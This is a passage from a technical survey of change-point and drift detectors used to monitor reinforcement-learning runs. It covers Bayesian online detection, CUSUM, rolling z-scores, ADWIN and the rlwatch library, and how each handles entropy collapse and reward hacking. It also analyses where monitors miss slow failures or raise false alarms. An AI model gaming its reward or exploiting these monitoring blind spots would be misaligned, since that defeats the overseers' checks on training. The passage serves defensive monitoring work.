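With the level known, the probability of a change passes 50% at step 308, two steps before CUSUM's alarm at h = 5. Reaching 50% takes less than 5.3 nats of evidence because the method adds up the probabilities of a change at step 300, 301, 302 and so on, whereas CUSUM scores only the best candidate. With the level unknown, the probability is 18% after the same eleven values.

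Changes in binary data take longer still to detect. *Non-stationary coin tosses* simulates a coin whose chance of heads rises from 0.3 to 0.6 after 100 tosses, and the method detects the change about 20 tosses late. Each toss after the change provides, on average, only 0.19 nats of evidence for it. A verifiable reward on a single answer is also binary, but averaging over a batch of 256 answers makes changes much easier to detect.

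### What the posterior probability means

If the prior is right, at most 5% of the alarms raised at a posterior probability of 95% will be false. This is not the same as a false-alarm rate of 5%. Every alarm on a healthy run is false, however high the posterior probability.

The prior in the example isn't right for faults, because a hazard of 1/200 implies that 92% of 500-step runs contain a change. Suppose only one run in ten has a fault. For the known-level version, the average run length is roughly the odds at the alarm level divided by the hazard. For a shift of one standard deviation, it is about 1.8 times that because the odds overshoot the alarm level. An alarm at 95% (odds of 19) then has an average run length of about 6,800 steps and goes off in about 7% of healthy 500-step runs. Among 100 runs, that gives about six false alarms alongside ten real faults, so nearly 40% of the alarms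 are false, rather than the 5% implied by the alarm level.

An alarm at 50% is far worse, because its average run length is about 360 steps and it would go off in three out of four healthy runs.

The same rule shows how to choose the hazard. If one run in ten has a fault, the matching hazard is about 1/4,750. That raises the prior log-odds from 5.3 to 8.5, so detecting the example fault with the level known would take about 17 values instead of 11. For false alarms, lowering the hazard this far has almost the same effect as keeping it at 1/200 and raising the alarm level from 50% to 96%, so the hazard is in effect part of the threshold. Small errors in the hazard matter little. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, a tutorial with the same title as the original paper, uses 1/60 on data generated with 1/80, which changes the prior log-odds by only 0.3 nats.

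A record of past failures would be a better guide to the hazard than a round number, and the measured spread of reward-hacking onsets could provide one. But the model treats every lasting change as a change point, including a harmless switch to harder prompts, so a hazard based only on faults would make it slow to adapt after such a switch. It seems safest to choose a plausible hazard, run the detector on healthy logs, and set the alarm level from the false alarms it raises there, as for CUSUM.

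The posterior gives a full distribution over when the change happened, which CUSUM does not. The method also automatically adopts the new level as its baseline, which is convenient after a benign change but dangerous after a harmful one. Fifty steps after a collapse, the probability of a short run length falls back and the curve looks settled again, so a monitor has to keep a record of its alarms.

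### Steady slopes

The model so far assumes that the level is constant between changes, but entropy in a healthy run often isn't constant. *Non-stationary coin tosses* notes this drawback of the method, which allows only abrupt changes and not smooth transitions.

Suppose entropy falls steadily from 0.60 to 0.40 over 200 steps, or 0.001 nats per step, with the same noise as before. No single step looks unusual, but a constant level fits a long stretch of the slope badly, and the misfit grows with the cube of the stretch's length. Splitting a stretch of L steps in half raises the log-likelihood by about g²L³/32 nats, where g is the slope in standard deviations per step, here 0.05. Each split carries a penalty of about 8.9 nats, of which 5.3 come from the hazard and the rest from the unknown level of the extra segment.

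After about 48 steps, the model favors adding a change. It then adds another roughly every 36 steps, at around steps 85, 121, 156 and 191. Because it represents the slope as a staircase, all five reported changes are false. Noise would shift where they appear, but more data doesn't remove them. Each stair is 0.036 nats high, almost twice the size of the fault in the example run, so a fault as small as that one would be hard to distinguish from the false changes.

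A lower hazard helps only a little. At 1/4,750, the penalty for each cut is about 12 nats, which makes each stair roughly 10% longer. Smoother data make the problem worse, because the slope is steeper relative to the noise.

The natural fix is to give each segment a slope as well as a level. The recursion stays the same, but the predictive distribution becomes that of a straight line fitted to the last r values. This adds negligible computation. Detection takes longer, however, because a new segment now has two unknowns. If the prior allows slopes of about 0.01 nats per step in either direction, detecting the example fault takes about 22 values instead of 17. A straight line is also the wrong shape for entropy that falls quickly at first and then levels off, so the model would still cut such a curve into pieces, though fewer of them. And if a collapse takes the form of a steady slide, a trend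 model will detect its beginning at most, and will then treat the slide as normal.

Autoregressive models account for the dependence between neighbouring values by predicting each value partly from the one before. Suppose neighbouring values have a correlation of 0.8 and the level shifts by one standard deviation. The first value after the shift adds 1.4 nats of evidence, but each later one adds only about 0.06, because the previous value already predicts most of it. Reaching 5.3 nats takes about 70 values, rather than the 11 needed if values were independent, even if the engineer knows the new level. Detection takes longer because correlated values contain less evidence of the shift. A detector that treats them as independent is faster only because it overcounts that evidence.

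*Confirmatory Bayesian Online Change Point Detection* (2019) models each segment as a Gaussian process, a flexible family of curves whose shape depends on how strongly nearby values are related. It also uses likelihood-ratio tests to check whether that relationship has changed. When the tests give a sound result, the algorithm uses it to adjust the Bayesian detector's settings to avoid false alarms and misses. Otherwise it relies on the ordinary Bayesian inference. The computation for a standard Gaussian process grows with the cube of the segment's length, and a family of curves flexible enough to fit any healthy run may also fit a slow failure.

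### Restarted versions with guarantees

Adams and MacKay gave no bound on detection delay or false alarms. Such bounds are hard to derive because the weight of a new run depends on every possible way of dividing up the earlier data, and the number of possible divisions grows exponentially. Alami, Maillard and Féraud (2020), in *Restarted Bayesian Online Change-point Detector achieves Optimal Detection Delay*, simplified the algorithm enough to prove guarantees for it.

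Their version assigns a forecaster to each possible starting step, and each forecaster predicts the next value from the data since its step. The data are zeros and ones. After k ones in n values, a forecaster's probability that the next value is 1 is (k + 1)/(n + 2). The detector raises an alarm as soon as any later forecaster has more weight than the one that began at the last restart, then discards all earlier data and restarts. A parameter η replaces the hazard in reducing the weight of new forecasters.

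If η is small enough, the chance of any false alarm between a restart and the next change is at most δ. If η is also large enough, the delay stays below a stated limit with probability at least 1 − δ. As δ shrinks and the healthy stretch grows, the delay is on the order of log(1/δ) divided by the information divergence. This has the same form as Lorden's result for CUSUM, with a false-alarm probability in place of the average run length, but here the detector doesn't need to know either distribution. In *Restarted Bayesian Online Change-Point Detection for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes*, Alami, Mahfoud and Moulines (2023) extended the guarantees to data with more than two categories and proved a matching lower bound. They note that their algorithm is biased towards detecting large changes.

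The guarantees are much weaker at realistic sample sizes. If a policy's rate of correct answers falls from 50% to 40% after 3,000 recorded answers, and δ is 5%, the upper bound on the detection delay exceeds 2,500 further answers. That is only about ten steps at 256 answers each, but the proof requires independent answers, and answers to the same prompt aren't independent.

The choice of η is also a problem. Both papers suggest about 1/n, where n is the number of values since the restart, which gives 3 × 10⁻⁴ for 3,000 answers. This has the right dependence on n, but it is too large for the 2020 theorem, which guarantees a false-alarm chance of 5% only when η is below about 2 × 10⁻⁹.

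*Distributed Consensus Algorithm for Decision-Making in Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandit* (Cheng and Maghsudi, 2023) compares detectors on a decision problem rather than a training curve. The detectors watched the payoffs of several options whose averages changed at known times. On simulated data, the restarted detector found 108 of 120 changes with a mean delay of 107 steps, while a generalized likelihood ratio detector found 60 with a mean delay of 99. The restarted detector's false-alarm rate was 0.024%, against 0.0003%, so part of its advantage came from a more sensitive setting. On click data from Yahoo's front page, it found 358 of 400 changes, while the likelihood ratio detector found 77. It also took about a third of the time and raised slightly fewer false alarms. Its advantage is clearer here, though the researchers had multiplied the click rates by ten, partly because some of the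 original gaps were too small to detect.

Cheng and Maghsudi also had neighbouring detectors vote before a restart. In the simulation, voting cut false alarms to 0.002% and the delay to 63 steps, but the number of changes found fell to 93. Voting works well when the detectors' errors are independent, but the channels of one training run come from the same batches, so a single odd batch can disturb several at once.

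No refinement of the algorithm can make up for too little data from before the shift. *A Note on Online Change Point Detection* (2020) proves that detection is impossible when the number of values before the shift, multiplied by the square of the shift's size in standard deviations, is below roughly log(1/α), where α is the permitted probability of a false alarm. With an α of 5%, and up to a constant factor, a shift of half a standard deviation needs at least 12 earlier values, and a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation needs at least 48. A detector that learns its baseline from the run itself could therefore miss the first faint signs of an early collapse.

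## Rolling-window drift tests and the choice of baseline

Window methods compare a channel's newest values with a baseline and raise an alarm when the two differ too much, so they don't need a model of the fault. On a training curve, the choice between a frozen and a rolling baseline often matters more than the choice of test. The detector computes a frozen baseline's mean and spread once, from early steps or earlier runs. It recomputes a rolling baseline's mean and spread at every step from the most recent window.

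### Z-scores against recent steps

The simplest window method computes how far the newest value lies from the baseline, in standard deviations:

z = (newest value − baseline mean) / baseline standard deviation

A common rule raises an alarm when z is above 3 or below -3. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, gives an average run length of 370 steps for this rule when the baseline is known exactly, and about 44 values to detect a shift of one standard deviation. On the example run, a baseline frozen at the healthy level puts the alarm lines at 0.54 and 0.66 nats. The lower line is the same as the earlier fixed line, so the rule is equally slow to detect this fault, and the added upper line doubles the number of false alarms.

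A rolling baseline does worse because faulty values enter the window and lower its mean. They also widen its spread while the window contains both old and new levels. This table shows the expected size of z after the fault for a window of the previous 100 steps.

| Steps since the fault began | Frozen baseline | Rolling baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 25 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
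| 75 | 1.00 | 0.23 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0 |

Within those 100 steps, the frozen rule has a 90% chance of raising an alarm, compared with about 40% for the rolling rule. After that, the window contains only faulty values, and the rolling rule raises alarms no more often than it would on a healthy run, so it may never detect the fault. If an engineer then repaired the run and entropy returned to 0.60, the rolling rule would be as likely to raise an alarm at the repair as it had been at the fault.

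### Slow change

Rolling z-scores are weakest on gradual trends. Suppose a channel moves by g per step and the whole 100-step window lies inside the trend. The window's mean then lags the newest value by 50.5g, but the trend also gives the values in the window a standard deviation of at least 28.9g. The expected z is therefore at most 50.5/28.9, or about 1.75, however steep the trend. Changing the window's length barely helps, since this bound approaches √3, or about 1.73, as the window grows.

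For entropy with the usual noise of 0.02 nats, the results are:

| Fall per step (nats) | Expected size of z | Chance of an alarm at each step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.27% |
| 0.0002 | 0.49 | 0.46% |
| 0.0005 | 1.02 | 0.74% |
| 0.001 | 1.44 | 0.30% |
| 0.002 | 1.65 | 0.002% |

A gentle slope makes alarms somewhat more frequent, but a steep one nearly eliminates them. The steep slope increases the spread of values in the window so much that ordinary noise can no longer raise z from 1.65 to 3.

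The rolling rule is more likely to fire at the start of a trend, while the window still contains flat values. If entropy is flat for 100 steps and then falls by 0.001 nats per step, the rule has roughly a three-in-four chance of firing in the next 100 steps. A test with a frozen baseline has an even chance of detecting the same decline within about 32 steps and is almost certain to detect it within 60. In many reinforcement-learning runs, though, entropy falls from the first steps, so the rolling window never contains a flat stretch.

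Fitting a straight line to the window measures the trend directly. Von Csefalvay's callback does this for the last 50 values of policy KL. With independent noise, a 50-step fit measures the slope to within about 0.01 standard deviations per step, so it would easily detect a slide of 0.05 standard deviations per step. However, the callback only logs the slope, and it prints a warning when the KL itself exceeds 0.5.

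### Medians instead of means

A single extreme value can also distort the mean and standard deviation. If entropy jumps to 1.00 for one step and then returns to normal, that value more than doubles the standard deviation of a 100-step window. For the next 100 steps, a new value would need to be almost seven ordinary standard deviations from the mean to raise an alarm.

The problem is worse in short windows. Iglewicz and Hoaglin (1993), in *How to Detect and Handle Outliers*, cite a proof that no z-score can exceed (n − 1)/√n when the baseline includes the value under test. For ten values the maximum is 2.85, so a three-standard-deviation rule can never flag a value. In their example, eight numbers lie between 2.1 and 2.6 and two lie above 8, but neither of those two has a z-score above 1.91.

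Their alternative replaces the mean with the median, and the standard deviation with the median absolute deviation (MAD), the median distance of the values from their own median:

modified z = 0.6745 × (value − median) / MAD

The constant puts the result on the same scale as an ordinary z-score when the noise is normally distributed. The two outliers now score about 26, far above the suggested cutoff of 3.5. Nearly half the values in a window can be outliers without making the median or the MAD arbitrarily large. *K2-Horizon* (2026) uses a rolling version, with a cutoff of 5, to flag loss spikes in pretraining.

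The robust score also stays high for longer after a large shift. If entropy drops from 0.60 to 0.50 and stays there, the ordinary score is expected to stay above 3 for the first seven faulty values, while the robust score stays above 3.5 for the first 19. But once most of the window is faulty, the median moves to the new level too. On a steady trend, the robust score is even less sensitive than the ordinary one, reaching at most about 1.36.

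### Comparing two windows

A two-window test compares a whole recent stretch of values with an older one. This uses evidence that is wasted when values are judged one at a time, as with the fixed alarm line. *An Empirical Study of Uncertainty Estimation Techniques for Detecting Drift in Data Streams* (2023) lists the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test as a common choice for detecting changes in distribution. The test compares the share of values below each possible level in the two windows, and its statistic D is the largest gap between the two shares. With n values in each window, the difference is significant when D exceeds c√(2/n), where c is 1.36 for a 5% chance of a false positive in a single test and 1.95 for a 0.1% chance.

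A shift of one standard deviation in normal data produces a gap of 0.38. For that gap to exceed the limit, each window needs about 25 values at the 5% level and 52 at the 0.1% level. The test can also detect a change in spread with no change in the mean, but it needs larger windows. Doubling the standard deviation produces a gap of only 0.16, so each window needs about 142 values at the 5% level.

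If two adjacent 50-step windows slide along the example run, the difference between them peaks around step 350, when the older window contains only healthy steps and the newer one only faulty steps. By step 400 both windows contain only faulty steps, and the difference between them has disappeared. The difference remains if the older window stays fixed on healthy steps.

### ADWIN's adaptive window

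Any fixed window length is a compromise, because a short window gives too little evidence of a small change and a long one reacts slowly. *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing* (Bifet and Gavaldà, 2007) presents *ADWIN*, which chooses the length from the data. It is designed to let the window grow while the mean is stable and shrink when the mean changes.

After each new value, the algorithm considers every way of splitting the window into an older part with n₀ values and a newer part with n₁. It discards the older part if the two means differ by at least

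ε = √( ln(4n/δ) / 2m ), where n = n₀ + n₁ and m = n₀n₁/n

The formula assumes values between 0 and 1. If the mean has been constant throughout the window, the chance of a false cut at any one step is at most δ. If the true means of the two parts differ by more than 2ε, the algorithm cuts with probability at least 1 − δ.

These guarantees need no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but they make ADWIN slow on a short curve. In the example run at step 400, with δ = 0.002, ε is 0.30 nats, fifteen times the size of the fault. A sharper version of the rule uses the variance measured in the window. Even with that version and the channel rescaled so that 0.50 to 0.70 nats maps to 0 to 1, the cut at step 500 requires a difference of about 0.025 nats. The fault is 0.020 nats, so ADWIN would probably miss a change that CUSUM detects in about ten steps.

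ADWIN suits a stream of individual verifiable rewards much better, because these are already zeros and ones and each step produces hundreds of them. In the earlier example, where the rate of correct answers falls from 50% to 40% after 3,000 answers, the gap typically reaches ε after about 1,100 more answers, or four or five steps. Dependence between answers to the same prompt again weakens the guarantee.

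Unlike a plain rolling window, ADWIN drops old data only after it detects a change. It can therefore detect a slow trend, because the gap between the older and newer parts of its window grows until ADWIN cuts the older part. The new level then becomes the baseline, as in Bayesian detection.

Some evidence supports adapting the window, though it comes from business process logs and a different test. *Detecting sudden and gradual drifts in business processes from execution traces* (2020) compares a fixed window of 25 recorded cases with an adaptive one that starts at 25. The adaptive window raised the F-score, which combines missed changes and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect detector, from 0.45 to 0.85. It also cut the mean delay from 110 cases to 28.

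### rlwatch, a monitor for reinforcement-learning runs

rlwatch is a small open-source library, written by one developer, that watches PPO and GRPO runs and sends a message when a rule fires. It shows how these choices work out in practice.

The entropy rule counts consecutive steps below a fixed threshold. According to rlwatch's *Entropy collapse* page, it raises a warning after 25 consecutive steps below 1.0 and a critical alert after 50, ignoring the first 20 steps of the run. In the example run, where healthy entropy is 0.60, the default settings would raise a warning around step 45 and a critical alert around step 70, long before the fault. The developer advises lowering the threshold for models that normally run at low entropy, but elsewhere calls 50 steps below 1.0 "always bad". That can't be right, because Verma describes collapses that start from an entropy of about 0.4.

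Requiring consecutive steps prevents isolated noise from triggering alarms, but one value above the threshold resets the counter. If the threshold were 0.58, the level of the example run after the fault, half of the faulty values would lie above it. A streak of 25 values below the threshold would then take an average of 67 million steps to occur. CUSUM avoids this because a value in the opposite direction only reduces its total.

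The policy KL rule is a rolling z-score. It raises a warning at three standard deviations above the mean of the last 100 steps and a critical alert at 4.5. rlwatch's *KL divergence explosion* page warns that this baseline will "silently follow slow drift" and offers a frozen alternative, which locks when the window first fills. Rolling remains the default for compatibility with earlier versions and because the developer considers it informative for a channel as noisy as policy KL. The default for gradient size is frozen because, according to rlwatch's *Gradient norm spike* page, gradients grow in most healthy runs and a late false alarm is less harmful than a missed explosion. Policy KL also grows in healthy runs, so the argument for freezing seems to apply there too, although a frozen baseline will fire on healthy learning. A frozen 100-step baseline also can't lock before step 100, so it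 would absorb a collapse that begins between steps 20 and 50.

A separate rule for slow reward hacking raises a warning when the mean reward has moved in the same direction for 50 consecutive steps and by more than 0.1 in total. rlwatch's *Reward mean drift* page acknowledges that such a drift may be either hacking or legitimate learning, and that the detector can't distinguish them. The way to find out is to read the model's answers. If they look good, rlwatch's *Playbook* suggests a longer warm-up or requiring a longer streak, which would also make the rule slower to respond if hacking began later.

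The larger problem is that the rule would hardly ever fire on an unsmoothed curve. Suppose mean reward climbs from 0.3 to 0.8 over 50 steps, with batch noise of 0.03. The noise is three times the average climb per step, so the measured reward falls on about four steps in ten. The chance of 50 rises in a row is less than one in 100 billion.

rlwatch's *Reward hacking proxy* page describes two further checks. One compares reward variance with a frozen baseline from 20 early steps. The other uses Hartigan's dip test to see whether individual rewards form two clusters, which the developer treats as a sign that some answers exploit a loophole. With a verifiable reward of 0 or 1, right and wrong answers always form two clusters, so this check would fire on most healthy runs.

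The only demonstration on a real model is rlwatch's *TRL + GRPO end-to-end (CPU, ~5 minutes)*. It uses reinforcement learning to fine-tune GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to answer "YES", with a learning rate 2,000 times the one suggested for a safe repeat. Entropy falls from 4.21 to 0.34, and rlwatch raises an alarm at around step 150. The developer calls the absence of alarms in the safe repeat a "no-false-positive guarantee", but one run without alarms is compatible, at 95% confidence, with false alarms in up to 95% of healthy runs. The documentation gives no detection delays or false-alarm rates measured across multiple runs.

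### Warm-ups, cooldowns and repeated tests

With a warm-up period, the detector skips the first steps of a run. This is useful when those steps are unusual, but otherwise does little to reduce false alarms. For the two-sided rule with a frozen baseline, skipping 20 of 500 steps lowers the chance of at least one false alarm from 74% to 73%. The detector also cannot detect any failure during the warm-up.

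A cooldown blocks repeat alarms for a fixed period. rlwatch's *Detectors* page gives a default of 100 steps between alerts from the same rule at the same severity, with a limit of 50 alerts per run. A cooldown reduces the number of messages but leaves the average run length unchanged, because the first false alarm comes just as soon. It can also hide a real fault. If a false warning comes at step 290 of the example run, the cooldown blocks further warnings until step 390. By then, 90% of a 100-step rolling window is faulty and the z-score has almost returned to normal. A critical alert could still get through, but a fault this small is unlikely to trigger one.

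Repeated testing greatly raises the chance of a false alarm. Iglewicz and Hoaglin calculate that the chance of drawing at least one value three or more standard deviations above the mean of a normal distribution is 0.135% in one draw but 12.6% in 100. Two-window tests have the same problem, although consecutive tests share most of their data. A 500-step run contains five non-overlapping pairs of 50-step windows. At the 5% level, testing only those five pairs gives a 23% chance of at least one false alarm, and testing at every step in between raises it further.

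Adding rules also increases false alarms. SigmaXL, a vendor of statistical software, simulated eight standard control-chart rules running together on one stream. The rules cut the average time to detect a shift of one standard deviation from 44 values to 9.7, but they also cut the average run length before a false alarm from 370 values to about 88. CUSUM with h = 5 detects the same shift almost as fast, and its average run length before a false alarm is 465.

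One solution is to set the threshold to limit the false-alarm rate over a whole run. *Finite-time Analysis of Globally Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) does this for ADWIN by making the threshold depend on the total number of steps, T, so that the chance of any false alarm is at most 2/T, or 0.4% for 500 steps. This stricter limit raises the difference needed for detection at step 400 of the example run from 0.30 to 0.48 nats.

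*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) instead calibrates its detectors empirically, on measurements of chatbot conversations. It chooses the most sensitive threshold at which no more than a set share of unchanged streams trigger an alarm. Limiting false alarms to 5% of unchanged 500-step runs would raise the frozen z-score rule's threshold from 3 standard deviations to about 3.9. The rule would then take about 500 steps on average to detect the example fault, compared with about 15 for CUSUM at the same false-alarm rate.

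## Why ordinary learning breaks the assumptions, and the proposed repairs

The false-alarm calculations so far assume that a healthy channel has a constant level, constant spread and independent noise. A policy that is learning breaks all three assumptions. Engineers also change the training recipe during a run, which can move a curve as sharply as a fault.

### Trends in a healthy run

Suppose entropy in the example run falls by 0.0002 nats per step without any fault, from 0.60 at the start to 0.50 at step 500. This decline of 0.01 standard deviations per step is far too small to notice over a short stretch, but a CUSUM with its baseline frozen at 0.60 accumulates it as evidence of a fault.

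Without noise, the total starts to rise once the decline exceeds the slack k. For a slope of s, this takes k/s steps. The total then grows with the square of time and reaches the threshold h after another √(2h/s) steps. With k = 0.5, h = 5 and s = 0.01, the alarm comes after 50 + 32 = 82 steps.

Noise makes the alarm go off earlier, because a few unusual values can push the total over the threshold. Knoth's software manual page, *Compute ARLs of CUSUM control charts under drift*, reprints average alarm times that include noise. The last column below gives these times for a one-sided CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5.62, and the third column gives the results of the noise-free formula for the same settings.

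| Fall per step (standard deviations) | Fall over 500 steps (nats) | Steps to alarm, ignoring noise | Average steps to alarm, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | never | about 1,730 |
| 0.0005 | 0.005 | 1,150 | 412 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 606 | 275 |
| 0.005 | 0.05 | 147 | 99 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 84 | 62 |
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 25 | 22 |

False alarms become about four times as frequent even if the loss falls by only 0.005 nats over the whole run, a quarter of the noise's standard deviation.

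Raising the threshold h barely helps. An increase from 5 to 8 prevented most false alarms on a flat curve, but on this slope it delays the alarm by only about eight steps. Avoiding false alarms throughout a healthy run would require a threshold of about 1,000, and the detector would then take about 160 steps to detect the fault at step 300.

A harmful decline with the same slope would trigger the alarm at the same step. The two curves have the same distribution, so no detector that reads only this curve can tell them apart. Harmless declines do occur in practice, since entropy clearly declined in the GRPO runs of Wang and colleagues while the models improved.

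Telling good change from bad therefore takes information from outside the curve. In *Walking the Tightrope*, Yang, Lu and Yu (2025) work on this problem while using reinforcement learning to fine-tune a model that reads chest X-rays. They use language models given a graph of medical concepts to write counterfactual chains of reasoning, then train the X-ray model on these so that it adapts without picking up harmful biases. Their method changes the training and doesn't provide an alarm, but it shows how much domain knowledge the distinction can require.

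### Correlation between neighbouring steps

Each batch adds new noise, but the policy at step 201 is the policy at step 200 plus one small update. If a few batches push entropy above its usual path, it tends to stay there until later updates bring it back, so high values follow high values even in a healthy run.

The simplest model of this is the AR(1) process, in which the correlation between values falls by a constant factor φ with each step of distance. The sum of many such values varies more than a sum of independent ones, because their errors don't cancel as well. Its variance is larger by the factor

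c = (1 + φ) / (1 − φ)

*The Multiple Change-in-Gaussian-Mean Problem* (2024) uses the term "long-run variance" for c times the ordinary variance. With φ = 0.5, c is 3. Suppose a test compares the mean of a long stretch with a known healthy mean and raises an alarm when they differ by more than three standard deviations. It should raise a false alarm 0.27% of the time, but if the engineer assumes independence when φ is 0.5, it does so 8% of the time.

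One repair is to require c times as much evidence for a change. *The Multiple Change-in-Gaussian-Mean Problem* describes this for retrospective segmentation, where each additional change point must improve the fit by more than a fixed penalty, and the repair multiplies that penalty by c. For 500 values, this raises the penalty from 12.4 to 37.3 times the noise variance. If the mean shifts by one standard deviation after 300 healthy steps, justifying a change point then takes about 43 values after the shift, compared with 13 without the correction. *Detecting A Single Change-point* (2022) instead uses simulation to raise the threshold until a test that ignores the correlation has a 1% false-positive rate on correlated data.

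*A communication-efficient, online changepoint detection method for monitoring distributed sensor networks* (2024) compares two such repairs in online detection. One estimates the long-run variance and the other raises the threshold. With 100 sensors, a shift of 1 and φ = 0.25, they had similar false-positive rates and delays. But the version that estimates the variance could not usually detect changes when the shift was small or the correlation was strong. The paper suggests that removing the correlation first and monitoring what remains is more reasonable.

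Correlated noise can make a sudden jump easier to detect. As in the autoregressive Bayesian model, the first value after the jump supplies far more evidence than later ones. For a jump of one standard deviation with φ = 0.9, it supplies 2.6 nats, compared with 0.5 for independent noise. A jump spread over 20 steps would have no such conspicuous first value. *Detecting Abrupt Changes in the Presence of Local Fluctuations and Autocorrelated Noise* (2020) proves a stronger result for retrospective detection. With positively correlated noise, its method locates change points without error in the limit of ever denser data.

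### Why alarms on smoothed curves mislead

Training dashboards often smooth their curves, for example by plotting 0.9 times the previous plotted value plus 0.1 times the new one. Even if the raw noise is independent, neighbouring points on the smoothed curve have a correlation of 0.9, so c is 19. Smoothing reduces the visible variance to a nineteenth but leaves the long-run variance unchanged. If an engineer measures the spread on the smoothed curve and treats the points as independent, the three-standard-deviation test on a long stretch is wrong 49% of the time.

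CUSUM has the same problem on a smoothed curve because it adds up values that largely repeat each other. Suppose one batch gives a raw value four standard deviations above the mean and the rest are exactly average. On the raw curve, with k = 0.5, this adds 3.5 to the total, which stays below a threshold of 5. On the smoothed curve, measured in its own standard deviations, the same value raises the total for 12 steps, by 6.5 in all. The alarm comes at the sixth step, and the plot appears to show a sustained change even though only one batch was unusual.

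EWMA also smooths, but its alarm limit accounts for the smoothing and it tests one smoothed value at a time. For the other detectors, the simplest precaution is to run them on the raw log and use the smoothed curve only for viewing.

### Noise that changes with the success rate

When a reward is pass/fail, the noise in its mean depends on the success rate. If each of N independent answers is right with probability p, the standard deviation of the mean reward is √(p(1 − p)/N). With 256 answers, the standard deviation falls by 40%, from 0.031 to 0.019, as the policy improves from p = 0.5 to p = 0.9.

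A spread frozen early in the run is therefore too large later. Suppose the success rate has reached 0.90 and a fault lowers it to 0.88. The drop is 1.07 standard deviations using the current spread but only 0.64 using the frozen one. Ignoring noise, even a CUSUM with the correct mean, k = 0.5 and h = 5 takes about 36 steps to reach its threshold with the frozen spread, compared with 9 with the current one.

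Underestimating the spread causes false alarms. Suppose the trainer moves from easy prompts with p = 0.9 to harder ones with p = 0.5, and the engineer updates the mean but not the spread. A threshold set at three of the old standard deviations is then only 1.8 of the current ones away from the mean, so a single-value rule raises a false alarm about every 14 steps instead of every 370.

Dividing by the standard deviation that the formula gives for the current success rate fixes both errors if the answers are independent. They usually aren't, because several share a prompt. With 32 prompts and eight answers each, a success rate of 0.5 has a standard deviation of 0.031 if the policy solves every prompt half the time, but 0.088 if it always solves half the prompts and never solves the rest. Learning could nearly triple the noise without changing the mean, as the policy becomes reliable on some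 types of problem and stops solving others. Estimating the noise from how much success rates differ between prompts in each batch avoids this error.

### Planned changes

Some change points are real but harmless, and the engineers who caused them know when they happened. When the trainer replaces the reference model with a copy of the current policy, policy KL drops to zero. Cutting the learning rate makes each update smaller, so entropy and policy KL drift more slowly. Harder prompts lower the reward. If the success rate falls from 0.8 to 0.6 with 256 independent answers per batch, the drop is eight standard deviations of the batch mean, and CUSUM raises an alarm on the first step.

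The obvious repair is to restart the detector at each planned change, but this leaves a gap in the monitoring while the detector estimates a new baseline. With four changes in a 500-step run and 50 steps of estimation after each, the gaps add up to 40% of the run. They also come at risky times, since a planned change such as a higher learning rate can itself destabilise training. If it does, the new baseline will include that instability.

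Restarting also requires a record of every change. A learning-rate schedule is in the configuration file, but software that selects harder prompts when the policy improves may switch at a step nobody chose in advance. The trainer has to log the switch when it happens, or the monitor can't distinguish it from a fault.

### Differencing, detrending and forecasting

**Differencing** replaces each value with its change since the previous step. A steady decline of 0.01 standard deviations per step becomes a harmless constant offset of that size, but a lasting shift in level becomes a single unusual value. If the original noise is independent, differencing also multiplies its standard deviation by √2, so the example fault appears as one value 0.71 standard deviations from normal. A three-standard-deviation rule would catch it about once in 90 attempts, and later values would give CUSUM no further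 evidence of the fault.

Differencing suits a curve that wanders as a random walk, where each step's movement is independent of the last. *Detecting Abrupt Changes in the Presence of Local Fluctuations and Autocorrelated Noise* adds correlated noise to this model. Its method, DeCAFS, can then separate sudden jumps from ordinary wandering, but a slow failure also looks like wandering under this model.

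Wandering also limits what any detector can do. Suppose that healthy entropy wanders by a random 0.002 nats per step beneath its usual noise of 0.02. A fault that lowers entropy by 0.02 nats supplies evidence at first, but wandering gradually becomes an equally good explanation for the lower level. Under this model, the total evidence never exceeds 2.5 nats on average, however long the detector runs. A fault would have to be nearly twice as large to supply the 9.2 nats needed for an average run length of 10,000 steps.

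**Detrending** fits a line or curve to the healthy part of the run and monitors how far later values fall from it. This works if the trend keeps its shape, but small errors in the fit grow as the line extends. A line fitted to the first 100 steps of the example run, with independent noise, is typically off by 0.87 standard deviations at step 300, which is almost the size of the fault.

Fitting a trend of the wrong shape is worse. Suppose healthy entropy decays exponentially toward 0.50 nats with a time constant of 200 steps. By step 300, it would lie about two standard deviations above a straight line fitted to the first 100 steps, and CUSUM would falsely signal a rise in entropy. Refitting the line as the run proceeds would remove this error but would also hide any harmful slope that lasted as long as the fitting window.

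**Forecast residuals** are the differences between each value and a prediction from earlier ones. For AR(1) noise, the prediction is φ times the previous value's deviation, and subtracting it leaves independent residuals. *Changepoint Detection As Model Selection* (2026) points out that estimating φ accurately requires knowing where the changes are, but finding the changes requires φ. An undetected shift makes the values on each side resemble their neighbours, which inflates the estimate. The method it describes, AR1Seg, can optionally remove some of the change points it finds, because the subtraction can create spurious ones.

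Forecasting also hides part of a real shift, because the forecast adjusts to it, as in the autoregressive Bayesian model. After a shift of one standard deviation with φ = 0.8, a CUSUM of the residuals with slack k = 0.5 rises once and then drifts back towards zero, because later residuals are on average only 0.33 residual standard deviations from their normal mean, which is less than the slack. The engineer needs a smaller slack, which makes detection slower.

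A forecast based on the learning curves of earlier runs wouldn't adapt to the fault in this way, but it assumes that the new run will learn at the same pace as the old ones, which is doubtful after any change to the model, data or learning rate.

### Control runs and fixed probes

A matched control run uses the same recipe and schedule as the monitored run. Subtracting its curve removes any trend or planned change that affects both runs equally, without a formula for either, but it also adds the control's noise. If the two runs have independent noise, the variance doubles and a one-standard-deviation fault provides 0.25 nats per step instead of 0.5. At an average run length of 10,000 steps, the approximate delay rises from 18 steps to 37. Averaging four controls reduces the delay to 23 steps. Giving the runs the same prompts in the same order also reduces the noise, because differences in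 prompt difficulty partly cancel.

Control runs are expensive, although a team that repeats a recipe can reuse them. They also have to be healthy and comparable to the monitored run. Runs that differ only in their random seed may settle at different levels, and a lasting offset between them looks the same as a fault. If the control and the monitored run contain the same bug, or learn to exploit the same loophole in the reward, subtracting the control removes the failure along with the trend.

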